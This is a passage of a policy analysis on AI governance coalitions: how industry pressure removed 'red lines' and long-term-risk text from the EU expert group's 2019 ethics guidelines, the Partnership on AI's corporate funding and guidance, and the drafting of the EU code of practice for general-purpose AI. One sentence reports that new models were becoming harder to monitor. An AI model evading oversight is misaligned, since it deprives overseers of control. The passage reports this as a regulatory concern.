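The highest figure is the least reliable guide to how people behaved. A professor at a large technical university may have nothing to do with a company's grant to another department. Access Now, a digital rights group with a seat on the expert group, took money from technology companies and still pushed for regulation and bans. Some ties were closer. Google and Microsoft funded the Oxford laboratory of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and Andrea Renda, a policy researcher, held a Google-funded chair. Both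 told EUobserver that the funding did not affect their independence. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence, so outsiders can't check how it dealt with possible conflicts of interest.

Few seats went to groups that represent the public. EUobserver found internal documents showing that the Commission had planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only after one of its member unions gave up its place.

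### The removal of the red lines

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Bergmann held several workshops and drew up a list. It included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

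A draft leaked in 2018 had a "Red Lines" section listing uses which "should not happen on EU-territory", according to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. When the group published its first official draft that December, the heading had become "Critical concerns raised by AI". The most important change therefore doesn't show up in a comparison of the published versions alone.

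EUobserver reported that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger said that industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl headed DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members included Google, Apple and Microsoft. She did not respond to either outlet's questions about this.

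These accounts come from members who lost the argument, but the leaked draft confirms that the wording existed and then disappeared. Companies held at most half the seats, so they could have lost a vote. Their threat probably worked because the guidelines were voluntary and would have been of little use to the Commission if the main companies had abandoned them.

Industry didn't win every dispute. When Google's representative suggested copying part of the company's own ethics guidelines into the text, other members refused.

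The published draft was already fairly mild. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* warned that mass scoring of citizens endangered their freedom, but asked mainly for openness about how the scoring worked and, ideally, a way to opt out. In the final version, published on 8 April 2019, the group moved its concerns from the chapter on principles to a list of examples at the end, next to a list of AI's benefits.

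The guidelines did keep a general limit. Some rights, such as human dignity, were absolute, and a system with no ethically acceptable trade-off "should not proceed in that form". But a company would have to judge for itself whether its product crossed that limit, and a list of forbidden uses would have left it much less room for interpretation.

### The dispute over long-term risks

The December draft also had a passage on dangers that seemed distant at the time, including conscious machines, AI systems that make their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group warned that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully. It considered such events unlikely but potentially very harmful, and recommended research to reduce the uncertainty. It also noted that its members had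 not agreed on the passage.

Only a footnote remained in the final guidelines, recording that some members thought such systems could pose long-term risks while many others considered this unrealistic. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote on his blog that he had helped Metzinger prepare text late in the process, but that none of it survived.

Here the known opposition came from academics. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Virginia Dignum, who works on AI ethics, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Smuha says that members argued about this until the last hour of the last meeting, and that they often did not split by stakeholder group. People who commented through the AI Alliance were also divided. Floridi's funding might suggest indirect industry influence, but there is no evidence that Google wanted the passage removed, and many researchers sincerely thought such risks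 were science fiction.

Having a member who was worried about catastrophe did not change this. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, belonged to the group, and two of the centre's researchers advised it, according to the centre's *EU ethics guidelines published*.

The subject no longer looks remote. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The removal therefore weakened protection from catastrophic risks, even though the final guidelines covered privacy and discrimination in some detail. A coalition with fewer companies might well have made the same mistake.

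### Ethics washing and the replies to it

Metzinger accused the companies of "ethics washing", which he defined in his slides as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid, discourage or replace regulation. He objected partly to the content of the guidelines and partly to their purpose, since he wanted binding rules approved by a parliament.

In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, a newspaper article published just after the guidelines, Metzinger called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. He praised their basis in European fundamental rights, but thought the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks and particular uses of AI.

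In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl called the guidelines a breakthrough by a very diverse group. She welcomed a plan to let companies and public bodies test the group's checklist before it became final. She argued that organisations using AI needed practical guidance, and that testing would help policymakers avoid unforeseen consequences.

Smuha answered the charge more directly, arguing that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics who disliked that should blame the mandate rather than the group. Many EU laws already applied to AI, nobody had suspended work on new ones, and the same group was preparing advice on regulation. After complaints about the December draft, the members set up a small legal team to separate ethical advice from legal duties more clearly. They also repeated that the guidelines were not meant to replace or discourage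 laws.

The group put off its discussion of regulation in November 2018 because the guidelines were running late. Klöver and Fanta thought the pause suited DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the pause was short. The group published its policy recommendations on 26 June 2019, about a month after the date Freshfields had expected, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The guidelines clearly didn't replace regulation, but it's much harder to say whether the Commission would have proposed a law sooner without them.

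### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The core of the guidelines was a set of seven requirements for AI systems:

- People can oversee the system and make their own decisions.
- It works reliably and resists attack.
- It respects privacy and uses sound data.
- Its decisions can be traced and explained.
- It avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone.
- Its developers consider its effects on society and the environment.
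- Outsiders can audit it, and people it harms can seek redress.

The Commission used five of these in its proposal for the Act, by EUobserver's count. It left out social and environmental wellbeing as "too vague for a legal act".

The Act turned much of the rest into duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their developers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, give clear instructions, allow for human oversight, and make the systems accurate and secure. Unlike the guidelines, which were voluntary, these duties are legally binding once they apply.

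The abandoned red lines had a mixed fate.

| Concern in the December 2018 draft | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Bans police use of live face recognition in public places, with exceptions |
| AI that people mistake for a human | Requires disclosure unless it is obvious |
| Mass scoring of citizens | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
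| Lethal autonomous weapons | Excludes military systems |
| Self-improving general AI and artificial consciousness | Nothing on consciousness, but the most capable general-purpose models must undergo checks for systemic risk |

So two of the items became prohibitions, even though the group had refused to call anything non-negotiable. The group may deserve some credit. According to Smuha, in its June 2019 recommendations it asked the EU to explore binding rules for the same "critical concerns". It also wanted governments to consider compulsory record-keeping, audits and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting these recommendations, although they disagreed about the need for new law. Pachl later described the part on regulation as "rather watered-down", but it went well beyond voluntary ethics.

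Others pushed in the same direction. In 2020 the Commission held a public consultation on its plans for AI, set out in a White Paper. 42 percent of respondents wanted a new legal framework, and only 3 percent thought existing law was fully sufficient. 28 percent supported a general ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. Two ethicists from the expert group complained that the White Paper showed the Commission had not listened to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

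The group made its final guidelines weaker than the leaked draft. The binding law that followed drew on the guidelines but was stronger in most respects. The case gives little support to the fear that a weak advisory text will prevent strong rules, at least where the government already intends to legislate. It does fit the view that a coalition's text influences later law. The Commission's 2021 proposal adopted most of the group's requirements and, like the guidelines, had no rules for advanced general AI. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models only later, and a separate code of practice now details them.

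### The influence of the open forum

The AI Alliance gave outsiders their main chance to change the guidelines. It had 2,656 registered participants by February 2019 and later more than 4,000. The consultation on the December draft drew 506 contributions.

Rugani (2023) argues in *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* that the group took many of them into account. The members linked the chapters more clearly, brought their terms into line with EU data protection law, and dropped a principle that AI should "do good". They also added a new requirement on AI's effects on society and the environment, and a section on tensions between ethical principles. More than 350 organisations and other participants then helped test the checklist, and the group published a more detailed version in July 2020.

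Rugani concludes that even the Act's rules on high-risk systems resulted, in a broad sense, from this participation. That is plausible for the general approach, since the Commission itself traced those rules to the guidelines and the testing. But Rugani relies largely on official accounts and on changes that matched the comments. A stronger test would compare the suggestions the group accepted with those it rejected, and look at who made them.

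Two of the changes also show the forum's limited influence. The requirement on society and the environment was one of the forum's clearest additions to the guidelines, but the Commission later judged it too vague to put into law. Commenters had requested the section on tensions for help when principles conflicted, while Metzinger and other critics saw the emphasis on trade-offs as a sign that everything had become negotiable.

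### The Apply AI Alliance

The Commission has since replaced the forum with one mainly about adoption. The European Commission's *Apply AI Alliance* describes the aim as finding solutions to obstacles such as high costs and a lack of compatible data or expert knowledge. Commission departments hold yearly workshops for each sector, pass the results to the AI Office (the Commission unit that oversees the Act), and present possible measures at an annual gathering. Anyone may join the online forum, but only organisations headquartered in the European Economic Area or Switzerland can enter the catalogue from which the Commission picks workshop participants.

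The Commission clearly moved from a mixed mandate towards promotion when it set the agenda. A participating hospital may still raise a safety problem, particularly one that discourages doctors from using AI, but a proposal to forbid some use of AI would fit the workshops less well. The Commission has separate bodies to advise it on the Act, so this gap is less serious than it would be if the Apply AI Alliance were the EU's only advisory body on AI.

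### The AI Act Advisory Forum

The Act requires the Commission to appoint an Advisory Forum that balances commercial interests with non-commercial ones, and small firms with larger ones. The Forum gives opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, where national governments meet. The Commission must also consult it when preparing requests for technical standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do three standards bodies.

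Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the 174 members until June 2026. In EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), 35 organisations and researchers protested that important discussions were going ahead without the forum. They said the Commission had discussed the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, in "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry. The forum's balanced membership could not influence decisions that officials took before it existed.

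The balance is in dispute. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) found that 36 of the 174 members, or 21 percent, represented organisations registered as non-profit. ECNL, a civil society organisation with a seat on the forum, concluded that only a fifth of the seats went to groups working for rights and the public interest. That is more than civil society's 12 percent share of the expert group at the end. The figure doesn't show that the Commission broke the balance rule, because academics can also count as non-commercial. But registration is a rough measure of public-interest representation, since trade associations can be non-profits too.

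The Forum first met on 19 June 2026 and again on 16 November. At the second meeting, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata represents commercial ones. Civil society now shares the leadership, unlike in 2018, when a former Nokia executive chaired the expert group alone. The AI Office also asked members to discuss AI companions or AI agents as possible subjects for advice, so the Forum was still choosing its first topics more than three months after the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act.

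## The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is a US nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities, charities and news organisations. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded it in September 2016, and Apple joined the following year. It publishes research and guidance on AI. It addresses much of the guidance to companies, including those that fund it, but can't make them follow it. The EU's expert group, by contrast, advised a government that could turn its advice into law.

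### Members and money

The Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* puts the membership at 142 organisations. A count of the names in the Partnership's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives roughly 25 companies and 28 academic bodies. Most of the rest are nonprofits, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Wikimedia Foundation, but they also include broadcasters, three UN agencies and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Companies therefore make up less than a fifth of the members, compared with nearly half of the EU's expert group. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all belong. Anthropic, which helped found an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is not listed.

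Companies provide most of the Partnership's money. They donate every year, while nonprofit members pay nothing. In 2024 companies supplied 80 percent of revenue and philanthropic foundations 14 percent, according to the Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* put total revenue that year at $9.0 million, so the companies gave about $7.2 million. Expenses were $8.4 million. The Partnership could hardly have lasted long without the companies' money, because it had run a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023 and its net assets had fallen from $13.9 million to $6.6 million.

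The corporate share fell to 53 percent in 2025, and philanthropy provided the other 47 percent. The annual report gives percentages rather than amounts, so the change could mean that foundations gave more, that companies gave less, or both. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a further $500,000 from Humanity AI, a philanthropic fund.

The Partnership treats its main corporate donations as general support, which a company can't reserve for a particular project. This makes it harder for a donor to buy a convenient result, but a dissatisfied donor can still leave. One civil society participant quoted in *Regulating Reality* described the Partnership as "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy". The same person thought it kept just enough distance from industry, since it would have no purpose if it did too much for companies.

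### The board and the choice of topics

The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. On an evenly divided board, either side can block a strategy if all its directors oppose it. The board approves the overall research plan and every new member, but has no say over the findings of individual projects. Staff run those projects with the help of steering committees, which members can join. Jatin Aythora of the BBC succeeded Jerremy Holland of Apple as chair in 2026, according to the Partnership on AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was chair from 2017 to 2023.

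If companies influence the work, they are therefore most likely to do so when the board sets the agenda. Such influence may explain some early gaps in the work, which Terah Lyons, then the executive director, discussed in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). The Partnership had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies and had taken no position on whether anyone should use facial recognition, which Amazon and Microsoft sold. But it had opposed algorithms that help decide which defendants to hold before trial, a product its founders were not known for.

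This fits the prediction that coalitions founded by companies leave out whole subjects, although three decisions are too few to confirm it. The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a position paper, so outsiders couldn't tell who had argued for what.

Most of the Partnership on AI's recent publications are about precaution, and they address present harms more often than catastrophic ones. In 2025 it covered AI's effects on workers, discrimination and deceptive media. A smaller part of its work promotes AI. For example, in 2024 it commissioned a film series from BBC StoryWorks about uses such as cancer screening and energy-efficient buildings.

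### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, which also sat on the EU's expert group, joined the Partnership in about 2019. It wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It resigned on 13 October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society had a shrinking role in the Partnership. It said it had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly. It also said that members disagreed too much to produce texts useful to Access Now, which wanted red lines and a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance. The letter was friendly in tone, and the group said it had learned from its year as a member.

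Lyons told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time, and that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years. She said corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because of the Partnership. Her main example was that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that recognises AI-generated video. This was weak evidence, because the contest was Facebook's own. Lyons also mentioned work on fairness, but declined to name the companies involved. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could be most useful.

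Underdal's law would have predicted the Partnership's silence on banning facial recognition. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members at the time, had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers. In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, both companies announced temporary halts to sales to the police. The timing suggests that public pressure achieved something the Partnership had not attempted.

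Access Now also had little leverage in threatening to leave. Industry representatives in the EU's expert group reportedly got the red lines removed by making that threat. But rights groups pay the Partnership nothing, so it mainly loses some credibility when one leaves. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which were members in 2020, are also missing from the 2025 list, although the ACLU remains.

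### Two projects on synthetic media

Claire Leibowicz, who leads the Partnership's media work, studied two of its projects in *Regulating Reality*. Both concern synthetic media, meaning images, video or audio that AI has generated or substantially altered. The first was the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a Facebook contest whose governance the Partnership oversaw. The second was the Synthetic Media Framework, voluntary guidance on transparency, consent, and the difference between responsible and harmful uses, for organisations that build the tools, create the content or distribute it. Companies were better represented in the Framework than in the Partnership as a whole. Its named participants include ten companies, six civil society or academic bodies and three news organisations.

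Leibowicz first reviewed both projects from personal experience, then held hour-long interviews with 23 people. Thirteen worked for organisations that had taken part: seven in industry, three in civil society and three in the media. The other ten were policymakers from North America and Europe who had not taken part and might be more critical. Several people who had been involved declined interviews because of employer restrictions.

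Leibowicz, who led both projects and knew several interviewees, openly discusses the risk of bias. The participants had also chosen to spend time on a voluntary scheme, so their criticisms are stronger evidence than their praise.

An industry participant who had worked on voluntary commitments called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind", and was surprised at how hard it was to get even minimal agreement among companies. A policymaker said companies had two motives, "making money and not breaking the law". Still, most interviewees saw value in working with companies. They thought people who had come to trust one another could move beyond their employers' official positions. Many valued voluntary guidance as preparation for regulation, but not as a replacement for it.

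The participants also learned about the limits of the technology. One from the media concluded after the contest that deploying deepfake detectors would be unethical. One from civil society was surprised that detection had improved so little since the contest. One from industry was "coming to terms with how limited labeling and disclosure is". These lessons don't protect anyone directly, but they could help lawmakers who plan to rely on labels.

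The interviews record opinions, not what companies did. The best evidence of a change in practice comes from the case studies that supporters of the Framework had to write about how they applied it. The Partnership on AI published 16 of these in 2024, from organisations including Adobe, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. The BBC, for example, described swapping interviewees' faces to keep them anonymous. Google, Meedan and Code for Africa supplied the last round in 2025.

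Compulsory case studies are unusual for a voluntary scheme, and they give outsiders something to check. But the supporters were describing their own conduct, and they had other reasons to label synthetic media. In 2020, Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and *The New York Times* had begun developing a system for recording the origin of images, and in July 2023 many of the largest AI companies promised the White House that they would mark AI-generated content. A stronger test of the Framework's effect would compare its supporters, before and after they joined, with similar companies that stayed out.

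### Guidance on advanced models and agents

In October 2023, about a week before the Bletchley Park summit, the Partnership on AI published a draft of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), which was open for public comment until January 2024. The draft gives advice on releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. According to the Partnership, experts from Meta, Microsoft, universities and civil society helped develop it.

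The recommendations depend on a model's capabilities and how its developer releases it. In a later checklist, the Partnership on AI (2024) counted a model as "frontier" if, for example, it was a breakthrough in scale or could act directly in the world. A developer that offers such a model only through a controlled interface can limit access and monitor use, which is much harder once people have their own copies. The Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* explains that the guidance also covers models that companies build into their own products without a public release.

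So a coalition founded by companies did address how to release powerful models, which counts against the prediction that it would avoid the subject. One likely reason is that members don't have to adopt its advice. In the bargaining model's terms, a company that dislikes a recommendation can ignore it, so it has less reason to block it. The Partnership can therefore publish stronger advice than its least willing member would accept as a rule. But the advice doesn't show what companies actually do. The Partnership followed up in 2025 with a progress report on how developers document the effects of their models after release, but it still relies on developers to act on the findings.

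Its recent work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with digital tools, has the same limitation. The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, one of three publications on agents from September 2025, warns that an agent's actions can directly cause financial losses or safety problems, and so recommends detecting failures as they happen. A research centre at Georgetown University provided seed funding for the project, according to the Partnership's *Agents of Change*. Madhulika Srikumar, who leads the Partnership's safety programme, has since argued that companies should build monitoring before a serious failure forces them to (Srikumar and Nguyen, in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale*). This work is precautionary, but no member has to install the monitoring.

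### The claim about the EU code

The Partnership also helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. It joined all four working groups and commented on several drafts. When the Commission approved the code in 2025, the Partnership's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* said that the final text included most of the Partnership's recommendations. It welcomed a standard form for documenting models, outside evaluations of some models, incident reporting, and the inclusion of risks to fundamental rights.

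The claim may well be true, but it shows agreement rather than influence. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, and the Partnership did not match its recommendations to particular changes in the drafts. Suppose it made ten recommendations and seven appeared in the final code. If four were in the first draft before it commented, and dozens of other participants also asked for two more, only one would be distinctively the Partnership's. It might have helped with the two shared requests, but nobody could say how much.

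Better evidence would be a measure that was missing from one draft, that the Partnership requested in a dated submission while few others did, and that the drafters then added in similar words. The evidence would be stronger if large developers had opposed the measure, or if a drafter named the Partnership as its source. A researcher could start with the advice the Partnership published for the drafters in November 2024, and would need to count the recommendations the drafters rejected as well as those they accepted.

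The Partnership's remaining requests are more informative about its independence. It wanted more guidance on what developers should tell the public, more detail on outside evaluations before and after a model's release, and legal protection for the evaluators. The Partnership had received 80 percent of its revenue from companies the year before, yet it publicly asked for closer scrutiny of AI developers. This is evidence against the simplest version of capture, in which funders decide what an organisation says, although companies can easily tolerate requests they expect regulators to ignore.

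The Partnership on AI says that US agencies also cited its work in 2024, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets US technical standards, and the Departments of Labor and State. These citations show that officials knew of its work, but not that it changed any of their decisions.

The Partnership has brought companies and some of their critics into the same projects, persuaded companies to publish accounts of their practices, and given governments detailed proposals. There is no good evidence that it has made a leading developer cancel or delay a product, and it probably could not do so unless a government made its recommendations compulsory.

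## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments for companies that develop AI models capable of many kinds of task. Independent experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants in industry, universities and civil society. The AI Act was already in force when they wrote the code, whereas the EU had no AI law when the 2018 expert group wrote its guidelines. The code is therefore a good test of whether a binding law keeps a coalition's text from being weakened.

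### A voluntary way to comply with a binding law

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market. Providers must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Those with the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (in EU law, large-scale risks arising from such models), report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

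The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with systemic risks. The European Commission (2025) describes it as a set of "concrete state-of-the-art practices" that providers can rely on to comply. In the text of that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) add that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

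A company that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati, of the think tank The Future Society, argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that this takes much more effort, which gives companies a reason to sign. They also point out that the Commission could make the code the official benchmark for everyone, even if the companies refused to sign it.

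The fallback in the bargaining model was therefore a law, the AI Act, rather than no rule. But the Act is general. For example, it requires companies to evaluate their models by "state of the art" methods without setting a minimum number of outside testers or days of testing. Companies that wanted a weaker code could hope that regulators would also read the Act more leniently.

### The drafters and their timetable

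The Commission appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024. One of their four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, which technical safeguards to use against it, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Participants could comment on drafts and attend meetings, but the chairs decided what to write, so no company had a formal veto. The Commission and the AI Board of national governments then had to approve the result.

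The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They had received nearly 430 submissions by the time of the first, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The finished code was due on 2 May 2025, and the chairs published it ten weeks late, on 10 July.

### The list of systemic risks

The November draft required signatories to treat six things as systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. They could choose to add others, such as major accidents or privacy violations.

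The chairs' December text, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, merged automated research into "loss of human oversight" and kept the other five headings, including discrimination. It also added a list of "additional risks for consideration", which covered privacy, child sexual abuse material, democratic processes and the environment. In November companies had been free to ignore most of these subjects, and now they would at least promise to consider them, although critics saw the change as the start of a hierarchy of risks.

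In March 2025, the chairs moved discrimination from the list of compulsory risks to a list of risks for "potential consideration", according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief from the European Policy Centre think tank, dates the change to the previous December, but the December draft still lists large-scale illegal discrimination among the five compulsory risks.

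Accounts of the final text also disagree, so it helps to go through the procedure that Samwald and colleagues set out in that text's second commitment and first appendix.

1. The company lists risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, mental health and democratic processes.
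2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products that use the model.
3. It adds four risks that always count: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The company then treats all the identified risks in almost the same way. It must analyse each one, evaluate the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The difference is that it must define measurable levels of capability for the four automatic risks, but may use other criteria for the rest if such levels don't suit them.

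Torchio and Goodger write that the final version of the code makes no distinction between systemic risks. That is nearly right for risks a company has already identified, but some risks are much easier to exclude before that point than others. A company must analyse cyberattacks regardless of its own view of the risk. It could screen out discrimination by arguing that simple hiring software also discriminates, so the problem isn't specific to advanced models. The AI Office would see a description of the screening and could challenge it.

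Protection against discrimination is therefore weaker than in November and December, though probably stronger than in March, because companies must now screen for it. Privacy never had a guaranteed place, but companies must now screen for risks to it too, which is a stronger protection than the option they had in November. The catastrophic risks kept their guaranteed places throughout, so the drafting left protection against them largely intact.

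### Outside evaluation, whistleblowers and publication

The November draft required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk. The chairs had not yet settled what counted as sufficient or who was qualified to do the testing. The final chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, requires outside evaluations in addition to the company's own. Companies must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time, with 20 business days considered appropriate for most methods.

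After release, the company must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules on security and disclosure, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

The code exempts companies from outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when a company searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second is when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The existing model might never have had an outside evaluation, since it can qualify by having been on sale before July 2025. But the company must know it in detail and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, and the new model must not score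 materially higher on relevant tests. Torchio and Goodger expect few new models to qualify, since companies want each release to stand out. Overall, the drafters strengthened outside evaluation considerably.

Whistleblower protection, by contrast, became weaker during drafting. In the November draft, signatories promised to set up reporting channels and protect the people who used them. In the final text, they promise only to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples of such a culture include telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not punishing those who report to the authorities. Torchio and Goodger call this a removal, but it is more accurate to say that the drafters moved the protections and turned them from a duty into an example. The EU's separate whistleblower directive still applies. The European Commission's guidance on this part of the code, *Risk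 responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), focuses on who inside a company should manage risk and covers the culture measure in less depth.

The public will also see less. Originally, companies would have had to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, with sensitive passages removed. Now they have to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office still gets the full documents, but possibly later. The November draft required companies to send the model report before deciding on a release. Now they must send it by the release date, but if the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

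| Subject | November 2024 | July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | Always count as systemic | Always count as systemic | Kept |
| Discrimination | Always counts as systemic | Companies must screen for it | Weakened |
| Other fundamental rights | Companies may consider them | Companies must screen for them | Strengthened |
| Outside evaluation | "Sufficient" testing, undefined | Required, with rules on access and two exemptions | Strengthened |
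| Whistleblowers | Duty to provide channels and protection | Examples of a healthy risk culture | Moved and weakened |
| Public transparency | Full documents, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary | Weakened |

Some other changes favoured precaution. The November draft would have let a company justify going ahead with a dangerous model by presenting a cost-benefit analysis. Under the final text, a company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, although it writes the criteria itself. The final text also gives companies firm deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

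However, the chairs dropped the numerical targets that had appeared in the December draft, such as the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. They explained in *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

The November draft is also an imperfect baseline. It calls itself "light in detail" and contains many open questions, so some of the later strengthening only added missing detail. The losses on whistleblowers and publication are easier to interpret, because the November wording was already clear.

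### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving technology companies privileged access. The chairs met model providers in separate workshops. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations had no access to these meetings, and insiders told the two groups that they never received the minutes.

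In the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where others voted on them. Officials usually considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil society organisations eventually got one workshop of their own, after the March draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights group, said officials told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

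Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Both complaints can be true. Nearly 400 organisations took part and only a little over 30 were invited to the provider workshops, so developers were a small minority, but they had the closest contact with the people writing the text.

Companies also attacked the content. Meta described the December draft as "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft told national governments that its requirements went beyond the AI Act. This was a serious legal objection, since a code meant to explain a law shouldn't add duties to it. Torchio and Goodger report that some experts also thought the code stretched the Act too far.

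In April 2025, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the US government had also opposed the code, in a letter from its Mission to the EU, according to Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Corporate Europe Observatory says the US government also pushed for a pause in carrying out the Act, and had already threatened tariffs in response to European taxes and fines on technology companies.

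The Commission denied any "structural favouring". Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said all participants could take part through the same channels. But the chairs' own November draft mentions workshops for one group only, which is hard to reconcile with his statement. Contact apparently grew closer towards the end. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that a few leading US companies were getting private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version.

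The two campaign groups also complained about the AI Office's consultants to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions (Euronews, 2025). One of the firms, Wavestone, had helped French companies adopt a Microsoft AI product, and another belonged to Accenture, a business partner of several model providers. Insiders said the consultants summarised written comments for the drafters, a task in which bias would be hard to notice. The groups didn't show that any summary was slanted, and a public management expert they consulted said such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest.

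Torchio and Goodger criticised industry's privileged access and the Commission's growing secrecy in the final months, and thought companies had won significant concessions. But they judged that the Commission had mostly managed an inclusive process skilfully, and called the final code an "acceptable compromise". They wanted its next revision to restore the whistleblower protections, add discrimination to the list of systemic risks, and give the AI Office interim reports before a model's release.

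### Whether access explains the weaker clauses

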